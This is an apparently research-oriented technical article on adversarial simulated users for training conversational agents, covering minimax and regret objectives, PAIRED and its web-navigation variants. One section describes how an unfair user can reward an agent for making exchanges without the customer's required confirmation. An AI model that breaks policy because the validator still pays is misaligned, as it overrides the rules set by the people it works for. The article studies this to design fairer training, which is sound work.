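# Solvability and regret constraints for adversarial simulated users

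## Adversarial simulated users and how they become unfair

A conversational AI agent is a language model that talks with a person and acts on their behalf through tools, such as functions that look up an order or issue a refund. Training and testing an agent takes thousands of conversations. People are too slow and expensive for most of these, so developers usually replace them with a simulated user, which is a program that plays the customer. In most cases this program is a second language model. An adversarial user is a simulated user that a developer has chosen or trained to lower the agent's success rate. It plays a difficult customer, though not necessarily a malicious one.

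The case for adversarial simulated users is that ordinary ones are too accommodating. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too uniform and cooperative, and they gave complete information at the start. When an agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. This "easy mode" raised agents' success rates above their rates with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7.

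The pattern does not hold everywhere. In *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), trained agents did better at two guessing games with people than with a simulated partner, because people volunteered hints where the simulator answered yes, no or maybe. On one game, the smaller agent's score rose from 0.61 with the simulator to 0.78 with people. But a customer service agent that has dealt only with easy customers may well fail with the first difficult one. An adversarial simulated user can expose that weakness before deployment or help to train it away.

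### The task and a running case

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database, tools and a written policy for the agent. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction hidden from the agent, and can't see the agent's tool calls. When the customer ends the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches the one state that counts as correct and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

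*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) represents a task of this kind as (g, s₀, V). The hidden goal g is what the customer wants, which is available to the user and the validator but not to the agent. The initial state s₀ is the environment before the conversation, here the shop's database. The validator V is a program that checks from the final state whether the agent met the goal. A rollout is one complete conversation, including its tool calls, and the learner is the agent being trained or tested.

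In one τ-bench task, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, has received an order of five items and wants to exchange two of them. He wants a mechanical keyboard with clicky switches in place of his current one, and a smart thermostat that works with Google Home in place of one for Apple HomeKit. His instruction includes a fallback in case the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB lighting, which is to take one with no backlight. He needs the fallback because the RGB model is out of stock. The shop has two near matches, one with a white backlight and one with none. The validator accepts only an outcome in which the agent has exchanged both items and chosen the keyboard with no backlight. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email or by name and postcode, and to get an explicit yes before any exchange. It also allows only one exchange call per order.

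GPT-4o failed this task in the transcript that Yao and colleagues print. It exchanged the keyboard as soon as Yusuf agreed. This changed the order's status, so the tool then rejected the thermostat exchange. Yusuf was a little awkward, since he declined to give his email address and described the thermostat only after the keyboard exchange had gone through. But he offered his name and postcode instead, he had mentioned "a couple of exchanges" at the start, and the policy requires the agent to check that the customer has listed every item. The task was solvable, meaning some agent could meet the goal using only what the user and the tools would reveal to it.

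### Why the easiest way to win is an impossible user

The plainest way to train an adversarial user is to reward it whenever the learner fails, while the learner trains to do as well as it can against that user. Let J(A, u) be the probability that learner A satisfies the validator when the user behaves as u. Minimax training then looks for

max_A min_u J(A, u)

where the adversary picks u to make J small and the learner adjusts A to make it large. Suppose the adversary's options include even one impossible user, u₀. Then J(A, u₀) = 0 for every learner, good or bad. A probability cannot go below zero, so u₀ is always a best choice for the adversary. The inner minimum is 0 whatever A is, and the objective no longer distinguishes a competent agent from a useless one.

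The impossible user is also the easiest optimum for the adversary to find. To beat a learner fairly, the adversary has to find something that this learner does badly, and that stops working once the learner improves. A user who never answers questions makes the learner fail on every task, however much the learner improves, and the adversary can find it without knowing the learner's weaknesses. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) describes the same problem in maze navigation, where the adversary places the walls and a minimax adversary has an incentive to wall off the goal completely.

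### How a user becomes unfair

There are more ways to make the goal unreachable in a conversation than in a maze. The table applies six of them to Yusuf's exchange. The validator changes only in the case where Yusuf asks for a swap that no tool can make, and there it requires that swap.

| What the user does | In the exchange case | Why the agent cannot properly succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives a needed fact | Yusuf never mentions the fallback, even when asked | Two keyboards fit what he said, and the validator accepts one |
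| Contradicts itself | He wants Google Home, then insists on HomeKit | No thermostat in the shop works with both |
| Changes the goal | He decides to return the keyboard for a refund | The validator still expects an exchange |
| Asks for something no tool can do | He wants headphones in place of the keyboard, and the validator expects them | The tool swaps only versions of the same product |
| Refuses to confirm | He never says yes | The policy forbids an exchange without a yes |
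| Ends the conversation early | He leaves before naming the items | The agent never learns what to exchange |

Several of these have fair counterparts. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds requests that no tool can meet, such as a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no seat option. The request is fair because the right answer is to decline it and finish the rest. A change of mind can be fair too. In another τ-bench task, Mei Kovacs asks to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp, and her instruction tells her to keep only the lamp exchange if the agent asks for confirmation. The validator checks for exactly that outcome. She also cannot remember her order number, but the agent can find it through her account. A user is unfair when its behaviour doesn't match what the validator will accept, or when it doesn't provide a fact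 that the agent needs and has no other way to learn.

Ordinary simulated users commit these faults by accident. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, automatically checks for users that depart from their script. Among 714 flagged conversations, 63.9% ended prematurely, 52.9% included a departure from the user's decision rules, and 28.6% had missing information. Some conversations had more than one fault. These percentages cover only flagged conversations, so they don't show how often these faults occur overall.

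The faults also differ greatly in how much they lower the agent's pass rate. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept a single GPT-5.5 agent and varied the simulated user. When the user strayed from its goal, the agent's pass rate fell by about 0.52 on average. The most common fault, giving information away too early, lowered it by only about 0.04. An adversary rewarded only for the agent's failure would therefore tend to stray from its goal, which ruins the task.

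### Hard, unsolvable and unrealistic

Difficulty depends on the learner. Yusuf's exchange was hard for GPT-4o in 2024, but a better agent, or the same one after training, might find it easy. Solvability does not depend on the learner, because a task is solvable if some agent could succeed given what the user will say and what the tools can do. A simulated user is realistic if people behave that way, but this determines neither difficulty nor solvability. For example, a real customer can hang up before naming the items, which makes the task unsolvable, while a simulated customer who recites every item number in the first message makes the task easy but is unrealistic.

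People leave things out, so making simulated users more realistic can make tasks less solvable. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for personas of varying expertise. In 17.1% of the cases where the agent lost points, it lost them only on requirements the user had never mentioned. Such requirements made up 22.9% of the losses for seniors and 6.2% for experts. In a further 11.2% of cases, the user had asked for a draft or a review first, so the agent was right to stop, but the checker still recorded a failure. One way to train agents for forgetful or unclear users without losing track of the task is to damage the user's message after it is produced, as *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) does. This keeps a record of both the original message and the version the agent received.

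Sounding natural is also poor evidence that a simulated user is valid. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) sabotaged simulated users in ten ways, including replacing the user's goal with a plausible alternative and removing the user's constraints. Evaluation methods from four earlier studies detected at most six of the ten.

A hard task is difficult to distinguish from an unsolvable one using only the learner's results. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail eight independent attempts in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so eight failures are weak evidence that a task is unsolvable. A success doesn't prove that a task is solvable either. If Yusuf withholds his fallback, an agent that picks one of the two keyboards at random will satisfy the validator half the time, even though no agent could solve the task from the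 information available.

### What unfair users do to training

Many developers train agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that runs the agent several times on the same task and gives each run, or rollout, a reward. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

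As Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write it, the advantage of rollout i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

where rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every rollout fails, every rᵢ is 0 and so is μ. Every advantage is then 0, and the rewards contribute no gradient. A minimax adversary that has found an impossible user has thus both won its game and stopped the learner from learning anything.

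Impossible tasks still waste compute. Qian and colleagues used 128 tasks per training step and eight rollouts per task, or 1,024 conversations. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, the learner would learn nothing from 256 of those conversations. A fair but very hard task also wastes compute while the learner always fails it, though it may become useful later.

An unfair user can do worse than leave the agent with no training signal, because it can also train the agent to break the policy. Suppose Yusuf never says yes, and in seven of eight rollouts the agent obeys the policy and fails. In the eighth, it makes both exchanges without his confirmation. The validator accepts this rollout because the final database is correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can be 1 when the agent acted without confirmation. With one success in eight, GRPO gives the successful rollout an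 advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so it pushes the agent most strongly towards the rollout that broke the policy.

Partial credit, a common remedy for sparse rewards, can do similar harm. *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that inconsistent users and faulty validators can make rewards "systematically misleading", and that hand-designed intermediate rewards may divert an agent from its final objective. If Yusuf often hangs up early and the keyboard alone is worth half a point, the agent scores best by exchanging the keyboard at once, which is the mistake GPT-4o made.

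### What unfair users do to test scores

Tests count failures caused by the user against the agent. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failures by GPT-4o in their shop and traced 4 of them to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, even though they had already refined the instructions over repeated trial runs. Human users also cause failures. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.61 for agents serving human users on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 0.75 after excluding the failures it attributes to the user or the environment.

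Adversarial testing makes such errors more frequent because it searches for conversations that fail, and an invalid user reliably produces them. *EVA-Bench* discards and reruns conversations in which the user broke its script, because the agent may have failed "through no fault of its own". Without such a check, a sharp drop in an agent's score could mean either that the adversary found a real weakness or that it began playing a customer no agent could serve.

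### What the constraints try to guarantee

Researchers have proposed several constraints, which guarantee different things. Two-agent regret, which Dennis and colleagues introduced with a method called PAIRED, rewards the adversary for the gap between a second agent's return and the learner's, so the adversary gets no reward for a user whom neither agent can serve. Single-agent estimates of regret have the same aim but don't need the second agent. For instance, they may compare the learner's results with and without privileged information. A solvability test admits a task only after a reference agent has completed it, which is evidence that the task can be done. Hidden goals with a verified solution start from a sequence of actions that the validator has already accepted, which guarantees that the tools can reach a correct final state. However, a stored solution does not stop the user from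 withholding a fact or hanging up. To address this, both StressSim, the optimised adversary of Sharma and colleagues, and the hand-written difficult users of Shim and colleagues include rules that hold the user to its goal during the conversation.

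## Regret between two agents: the PAIRED method

PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, uses a second agent to determine whether a learner fails because it is weak or because the task is impossible. Dennis and colleagues developed it in 2020 for mazes and a simulated robot, so the original evidence does not cover conversation.

### Environments with free parameters

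PAIRED is a method for unsupervised environment design, a problem that Dennis and colleagues defined in the same paper. A developer who trains an agent in simulation usually has to specify which tasks it will meet and how often. This is a lot of work, and it is easy to miss cases. In unsupervised environment design, the developer supplies an environment with some features left open, and an algorithm sets these free parameters during training. In a maze, the parameters are the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent. For a simulated customer, they could include which facts he gives, how soon, and whether he will confirm an exchange.

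The formal model extends the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent takes actions, sees only part of the environment's state and collects rewards. A transition function gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the agent's action. Dennis and colleagues add a set Θ of free parameters that also affect the transition function. The parameters can change at every time step, so the model covers both a maze fixed in advance and forces that change during an episode.

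An environment policy then sets the parameters. It takes the learner's current policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and returns a probability distribution over parameter settings. Environment design methods differ in which environment policy they use.

### Random, minimax and minimax-regret design

Designing tasks without knowing which ones the agent will later face resembles the decision-theory problem of choosing when the possible situations are known but their probabilities are not. Dennis and colleagues match three methods of environment design to three classical answers to that problem. Let J(A, u) be the return of agent A under setting u, meaning its total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. In the customer-service case, u is the user's behaviour and J is the probability of success, as before.

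Random design, which roboticists call domain randomisation, draws every setting with equal probability and ignores how the learner is doing. It corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all situations as equally likely and picks the policy with the best average. Minimax design corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin principle, which picks the policy with the best worst case. Minimax-regret design follows Leonard Savage. It compares the learner under each setting with the best that any agent B could do there, and looks for

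min_A max_u [ max_B J(B, u) − J(A, u) ]

The quantity in brackets is the regret, which is 0 for a user whom nobody can serve.

Two examples in the paper show how the rules can disagree. The first compares a policy that always scores 0 with one that scores 100 in one environment and −1 in another. Maximin picks the policy that always scores 0 because its worst score is higher, although it never succeeds. In the second example, a score of 75 counts as success. One policy scores 75 in all five environments, while each of five others scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth. The others average 80, so the averaging rule picks one of them, and that policy fails in an environment where it could have succeeded. Minimax regret picks the sensible policy in both examples. In the second, the policy that always scores 75 is never more than 25 points below the best available score, while each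 of the others is 100 points below it once.

The link between the two problems extends beyond these three rules. One policy totally dominates another if its worst result is better than the other's best. A reasonable ranking of deterministic policies under uncertainty respects total domination and treats policies with the same certain outcome as equal. Dennis and colleagues prove that, for finite environments, every such ranking corresponds to some environment policy, which is a way of generating training tasks. They also prove the converse.

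### How PAIRED works

Regret as defined above requires the best possible agent, which nobody has. PAIRED uses a second agent in training instead, called the antagonist. The learner is the protagonist. Despite its name, the antagonist attempts the same tasks as the learner, and it is an opponent only in that its success raises the adversary's reward. All three players start from random parameters, and each round of training has four steps:

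1. The adversary proposes a setting u, such as a maze.
2. The learner attempts the task several times, and the antagonist attempts the same task several times.
3. The algorithm computes the regret, J(B, u) − J(A, u), where B is now the antagonist.
4. A reinforcement-learning update changes all three players. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the learner receives its negative.

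The true returns are unknown, so step 3 needs an estimate. With M rollouts per agent, Dennis and colleagues use

regret ≈ maxᵢ rᵢ(B) − (1/M) Σⱼ rⱼ(A)

which is the antagonist's best rollout minus the learner's average. They found that this reduced noise and gave the adversary a more accurate reward for tasks that were difficult but solvable.

Step 4 also varied in practice. When the aim was to solve longer mazes, both agents learned better from the ordinary reward for reaching the goal, while the adversary still received the regret. Dennis and colleagues suggest that regret is a noisy reward for an agent because it depends partly on the other agent's luck. In the experiments on transfer to new mazes, however, PAIRED worked best when both agents optimised regret.

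### Three users compared

Suppose an adversary can choose among three simulated customers. The first is cooperative, the second is slow to say what he wants but will answer the right questions, and the third is impossible to serve.

| User | Learner's return | Antagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Slow to disclose, but solvable | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
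| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax adversary picks the impossible user because the learner's return is lowest with that user, while an adversary rewarded for regret picks the slow one. Random design would pick each of the three users a third of the time, so the learner would spend a third of its conversations with the impossible user and learn nothing from them.

The scores change as the learner improves. If its success rate with the slow user rises to 0.75 while the antagonist's stays at 0.80, the regret falls to 0.05 and the adversary has to find another weakness. The regret for the impossible user remains zero.

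The sampled estimate is less strict than the true regret. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and each agent gets four rollouts. If the antagonist's success rate is q, its best rollout scores 1 unless all four fail, so the expected estimate is 1 − (1 − q)⁴ minus the learner's success rate. This gives about 0.10 for the cooperative user, 0.70 for the slow one and 0 for the impossible one, so the order of the three users is unchanged.

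But if Yusuf Rossi withholds his fallback, both agents have to guess between two keyboards, and each is right half the time. The true gap between them is 0, yet the estimate averages 0.44, well above the figure for the cooperative user. Taking the best rollout excludes users whom no agent can ever satisfy, but it still admits users whom agents can satisfy only by luck.

### Why the tasks start easy

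In many environments, an adversary that maximises regret does better with the easiest task that the learner still fails than with the hardest solvable task. Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain why in *PAIRED*. If the antagonist is perfect and the learner always scores zero, the regret equals the antagonist's score, which is higher on easy tasks when the reward includes a bonus for speed.

The mazes had such a bonus, since an agent that reached the goal on step m, out of at most T, earned 1 − 0.9m/T. With a limit of 250 steps, if the learner fails a maze, the adversary earns 0.964 when the antagonist solves it in 10 steps but only 0.64 when the antagonist takes 100. The adversary therefore begins with short mazes and moves to longer ones once the learner has mastered them. This produces a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of rising difficulty, without anyone writing it.

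The argument depends on the bonus for speed. The τ-bench validator gives a reward of 1 for a correct final state regardless of the conversation's length, so with a perfect antagonist, the adversary would get no extra reward for choosing the simpler customer.

### What the theorems guarantee

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED produces a minimax-regret learner under two assumptions. The first is that the three players are in a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing only its own strategy. The second is that the adversary and the antagonist are playing a joint best response to the learner, so no coordinated change by the pair would increase the regret. The proof treats the pair as a single player. The learner loses whatever this player gains, so the game is two-player and zero-sum, and the minimax theorem implies that the learner has the lowest possible worst-case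 regret.

A weaker result holds without the assumption about coordination. At any Nash equilibrium, the learner does at least as well as the antagonist in every setting. The learner could always copy the antagonist, which would make the regret 0, so the regret at equilibrium can't be above 0. The adversary has already chosen the setting with the highest regret, so the regret can't be above 0 in any other setting. The strength of this guarantee depends on how well the antagonist performs.

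Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, stress that such results describe an equilibrium without promising that training will reach one.

Another theorem concerns the property that matters most here, which is succeeding wherever success is possible. It makes three assumptions about the environment:

- Every achievable return counts as either a success or a failure.
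- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either class.
- Some policy succeeds under every setting where any policy can.

Minimax regret then selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. Let C be the gap between the worst success and the best failure. If a policy succeeds wherever it can, its return on each task is in the same class as the best possible return, so its regret is below C. A policy that fails a solvable task has a regret of at least C on that task, so minimising the worst-case regret rules it out. Unsolvable tasks don't change this result, because every policy fails them and the regret stays below C. Maximin lacks this protection, as the example with scores of 100 and −1 shows.

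A validator that gives a reward of 1 or 0 fits these assumptions only if the agent always passes or always fails with a given user. An agent that passes 30% of its rollouts has an average return of 0.30, which belongs to neither class. The last assumption can also fail, because two users may look alike to the agent but need different treatment.

### The maze and robot experiments

In the maze experiments, an agent had to find a goal while seeing only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid. The adversary built each maze in a 13 × 13 area by placing the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random placement and with the same adversary trained by minimax. They also tried minimax training with small populations of agents and adversaries. They ran each method with five random seeds.

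To track the mazes' solvability and complexity, the researchers measured the shortest path from start to goal, counting a maze with no path as zero. This length kept rising during training only under PAIRED. Because the measure combines solvability with complexity, it doesn't give the share of mazes that were solvable, but a steady rise is hard to achieve if many mazes are blocked. PAIRED's learners also solved mazes with longer paths, averaging about 15 steps. Both forms of minimax training ended close to random placement on this measure.

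In another version, the adversary went through the grid square by square and chose whether to place a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing. The average solved path then fell to about 2 steps. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind produces more impossible mazes. Neither agent can then learn, the regret stays at zero, and the adversary gets no signal to guide it towards solvable mazes. PAIRED removes the reward for impossible tasks, but it can't recover if nearly all the early tasks are impossible. Dennis and colleagues advise designing the adversary's options so that even random choices often give a feasible task.

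They then tested the trained agents on new mazes, with ten attempts for each of the five seeds. All the methods did well in simple rooms, although minimax was significantly worse when there were 50 blocks. The gap widened in mazes that a person had designed to be hard. In Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts, against 10% for minimax and none for random design. In Maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of attempts (nine of 50), and the other two methods' agents never did.

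In the robot experiment, the adversary applied extra torque to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper, up to a limit that rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's strength over 300 training iterations. At 100%, the minimax adversary could make hopping impossible, and it drove the learner's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible without a tuned limit, and its learner performed better when the experimenters changed the robot's mass and friction.

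In this experiment, the adversary observed only the time step and applied the same torques to both agents. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes other robotics trials in which the adversary altered a joint's resistance during the episode. In those trials, it appeared to tell the two agents apart and favour the antagonist.

Other methods have since overtaken PAIRED on mazes. Jiang and colleagues tested prioritised level replay, which stores randomly generated mazes and reuses those with the most apparent learning potential. After fewer than 250 million training steps, it significantly outperformed PAIRED trained for 3 billion. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained PAIRED again with a budget of 25 blocks per maze. It solved 24% of attempts on 12 test mazes, while an improved form of level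 replay solved 64%. PAIRED reached 59% once the researchers encouraged all three players to explore more and had the learner imitate the antagonist.

*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PAIRED as the first principled approach to environment design but leaves it out of the main comparison because PAIRED's extra agents and rollouts made the computation too different. The PACE method scores a maze by how much training on it changes the learner's parameters. Learners trained with this method solved 96.4% of attempts on 12 human-designed mazes, averaged over the middle half of the results, compared with 80.8% for the best older method tested.

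### Web navigation and Flexible b-PAIRED

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) applies PAIRED to a setting closer to customer service. The agents filled in website forms, for example to book a flight, using an instruction that listed the customer's details. An agent earned 1 for completing the task and −1 for failing it, with partial rewards for correct fields and a small penalty for each step.

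The adversary designed the websites by choosing the number of pages and filling them with 40 types of ready-made element, such as text boxes, menus and shopping carts. At each turn it could also add nothing. Of the 40 types, 26 were active, which meant they counted towards the task, and the other 14 served mostly as distractions.

Unlike a simulated user, this adversary couldn't leave the agent without a fact it needed. Whenever it added an active element, the software added the matching detail to the agent's instruction, so a form with a first-name field always came with a first name to enter. The experiment therefore tests whether regret can control difficulty, but gives little evidence on whether regret keeps out impossible tasks.

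PAIRED with a fixed antagonist failed to learn in this setting. Gur and colleagues point out that the two agents often earn very similar rewards early in training, which makes the regret too small to guide the adversary. A fixed antagonist may also stop improving, and the adversary then has no way to push the learner further. Their alternative, Flexible PAIRED, gives the antagonist's role to whichever agent does better on the current website:

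regret = max(R₁, R₂) − ½(R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two agents' returns. This is half the absolute difference between them. For the three customers above it gives 0.025, 0.25 and 0, so the ranking stays the same. The formulas come apart when the learner is ahead. If the learner scored 0.80 and the antagonist 0.30, the original regret would be −0.50, whereas the flexible version gives 0.25 and the weaker agent has something to learn from the task.

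The theoretical drawback is that the adversary no longer has a fixed partner, which breaks the assumption of a joint best response. Dennis and colleagues had tried the same idea in their mazes, where it did worse than a fixed antagonist, though still better than minimax or random design on the hard mazes.

Flexible b-PAIRED adds a budget that ties the number of elements to the agents' performance. The adversary is trained to minimise an extra term, the better agent's return multiplied by the sum of the log-probabilities of skipping. Because these logarithms are negative, the adversary lowers the term by skipping less when the return is positive, which makes the website more complex, and by skipping more when the return is negative. The mechanism relies on failure giving a reward of −1. If the validator gave 0 instead, the term would vanish whenever both agents failed, which is when the task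 should become easier.

Gur and colleagues tested the agents on login, address, payment, flight-booking and shopping sites not seen in training, at four levels of difficulty. The flexible version clearly improved on PAIRED, and adding the budget helped both versions. With both changes, the agents reached more than 80% success at the easiest level. A baseline that made websites harder on a fixed schedule did well at first, then did worse once the sites became too hard for its agent. Jaques and Dennis report a 75% success rate for the improved method, four times that of the strongest curriculum baseline.

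*Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), a later version of this work, explains more clearly why regret alone was not enough. Its example is a chain of N steps with a reward only at the end, in an environment where every task is solvable. The best agent always earns 1, so the adversary maximises regret by minimising the learner's chance of success. It can do so by lengthening the chain, because the chance of reaching the end through random exploration shrinks exponentially with N. When every task is solvable and speed earns nothing, maximising regret against a perfect agent is therefore equivalent to minimax and produces no curriculum.

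Their remedy, a method called CoDE (Compositional Design of Environments), keeps a flexible form of regret and adds an explicit reward for difficulty. The adversary gains from each added element if the best agent's return is above one threshold, and loses from it if that return is below a lower threshold. Failure by every agent now tells the adversary to simplify the task. With two agents in each method, the success rates on the test sites were:

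| Test site | PAIRED | CoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 20% | 92% |
| Address | 8% | 98% |
| Payment | 16% | 93% |
| Flight booking | 20% | 95% |
| Shopping | 6% | 95% |

Most of the improvement came from the difficulty reward. That reward alone was enough for easier tasks such as payment, but on more complicated tasks the agents did better when the adversary was also rewarded for regret. Counting elements is a crude measure of difficulty, and Gur and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks have no such count, which leaves regret as the only reward. Results were also weaker when the adversary built its sites from 3,500 elements taken from 200 real websites. Success then ranged from 63% on one level of the login task to 9% on the hardest payment task.

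## Applying two-agent regret to a user in conversation

Training a simulated user on PAIRED's regret, the gap between two agents' returns, is still a proposal by analogy, and no published system appears to do it. Several systems train or search for a difficult user but keep it fair in other ways.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, come closest. In their method, MASP, an agent tries to move a user towards a target state of mind, such as a willingness to give to charity. The user's reward at each turn is

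r = −w₁ Δs + w₂ q

where Δs is the progress the agent has just made, q is a judge's verdict on whether the reply was rational (−1, 0 or 1), and w₁ and w₂ are weights. A further penalty keeps the user's wording close to that of an earlier model that had learned by imitation. In charity persuasion with hard users, MASP's agent succeeded in 78.8% of conversations, against 57.6% for an agent that had only imitated example dialogues. But a user who never budges loses nothing on the first term, so the judge and the penalty have to do all the work of excluding impossible users. Under two-agent regret, that user would earn nothing unless a second agent could win it over.

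Other systems train the user for different purposes. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent together with a population of simulators, which stops the agent from overfitting to any one simulator's habits. Cai and colleagues cite this work as an example of co-training the user, but its aim is variety. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulated customer for realism, while *GenEnv* rewards an environment simulator for matching its tasks to the agent's ability. Sharma and colleagues search for users that are difficult for a single agent and penalise invalid conversations.

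### What the two agents must share

It is easy to give two agents the same maze, because a maze stays the same whatever they do, but a user's replies depend on what the agent says. If the learner asks Yusuf Rossi for his email address and the antagonist asks for his postcode, the conversations diverge at once. A fixed script would be identical for both agents, but Yusuf's replies would then not match their questions.

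What the agents can share is the user's policy, the rule that turns the conversation so far into the next message. PAIRED's formal model has room for this, since a user policy can be one of its free parameters. The rest of the task must match too:

| What both agents share | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Hidden goal and validator | The antagonist gets an easier request |
| Initial state | The first agent's exchange has already changed the order's status |
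| Disclosure rules | Yusuf tells only one agent about his fallback |
| User policy | The gap reflects two different users |
| Random seed, where possible | One agent meets a luckier version of the user |
| Tools, shop policy and turn limit | One agent has more ways to succeed |

Disclosure rules state which facts the user gives and what prompts him to give them. Yusuf's rules might require him to give his name and postcode to any agent that asks who he is, and to give his fallback choice to any agent that tells him the RGB keyboard is out of stock. He can still be curt or disorganised when he gives these facts.

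Rules written in code are the surest way to treat both agents alike. The rule-based user that Cai and colleagues built reads the agent's message and looks up the reply, so the same question in the same situation always gets the same answer. But such rules need testing. In one of Cai and colleagues' programming tasks, a counter ignored turns in which the agent both asked and answered a question, which deadlocked 41% of episodes. If both agents encountered this fault, the adversary would at least gain nothing from it.

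Even changing the language model behind the user can shift the scores. *Not Every User Says It All* reports a small experiment in which one agent trained with a 20-billion-parameter user and another with a 120-billion-parameter user. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outscored the other with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points respectively, but this pattern had disappeared after eight passes. In two of Cai and colleagues' runs, agents' success rates with the rule-based user and with a language-model user differed by 0.29. A loop that mixes kinds of user should therefore choose the kind once per task and use it for both agents.

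A shared random seed helps less here than in a maze. A language model samples its words at random, and the same seed guarantees the same reply only while the two conversations are identical. The loop can still fix some of the user's behaviour before either conversation starts, such as whether Yusuf misremembers his postcode at first, and use it with both agents.

### The training loop

With those conditions in place, one round of training could run as follows:

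1. Draw a task (g, s₀, V) from a fixed stock, together with its disclosure rules.
2. The adversary writes an instruction u for the user. It controls the user's manner and the order and timing of what he says, within the disclosure rules.
3. Draw M random seeds and use each to settle the user's chance behaviour.
4. For each seed, reset the environment to s₀ and let learner A serve the user. Then reset it again and let antagonist B serve the same user. Neither agent sees g, and nothing tells the user which agent it is facing.
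5. The validator scores every final state. Let a and b be the average scores of A and B.
6. Reward the adversary with b − a, and reward each agent for its own successes.
7. Update all three models and return to step 1.

The loop uses the antagonist's average score across rollouts, whereas PAIRED used the score of its best rollout, because taking the best of several rollouts rewards lucky guesses. The loop also rewards the agents for success, as Dennis and colleagues did for longer mazes.

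In this version, a separate model with frozen weights plays the user, following the adversary's instruction. A developer could instead train the user model directly. That would allow subtler behaviour, but the same model would be rewarded for helping in one conversation and obstructing in the next.

### Rare users and weak antagonists

Such a loop is attractive mainly because it could find the rare users with whom an agent's usual behavior fails. Suppose 99 customers in 100 want a single exchange. An agent that makes the first exchange as soon as the customer agrees, as GPT-4o did with Yusuf, will have a high average score but fail the hundredth customer.

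Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of failure in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, because the right and wrong goals nearly always coincided in training. They prove that an agent can come close to the best average return while pursuing the wrong goal, if the cases that separate the two goals are rare enough. If the agent can see which situation it is in, it can't come close to minimax regret while pursuing the wrong goal, because an adversary would concentrate on the rare cases, where pursuing that goal leads to high regret.

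The experiments used simulated mice in grid mazes. In one environment, the mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, usually in the top left corner. Mice trained on random mazes learned to head for the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had cheese elsewhere. With regret-based training, 1% was enough to prevent this. The adversaries stored and replayed high-regret mazes, and some also edited them. They estimated regret without a second agent, so the results support regret as an objective more than they support PAIRED's way of measuring it.

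An antagonist can only reveal weaknesses that it doesn't share with the learner. Suppose the best possible agent would succeed with a certain user 90% of the time, but the learner and the antagonist come from the same base model and both succeed only 5% of the time. The true regret is 0.85, but the measured regret is 0. The adversary then has no more incentive to choose this user than an impossible one, even though the learner could gain a great deal from this user. If both agents habitually exchange the keyboard too soon, the loop will tend to avoid Yusuf.

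The mouse experiments show how much damage a poor estimate of regret can do. In a second environment, the mice collected keys to open chests. Training mazes usually had more chests than keys, while the rare mazes used for testing had more keys than chests. One version of the adversary estimated regret as the best return any mouse had achieved in a maze minus the current average. High returns were unlikely by chance in the rare mazes, so the estimate tended to be too low there. With this estimate, the adversary that edited mazes did worse than random selection. When the researchers calculated the best return exactly, the same adversary was robust at every positive proportion of rare mazes they tried, down to one in 100,000.

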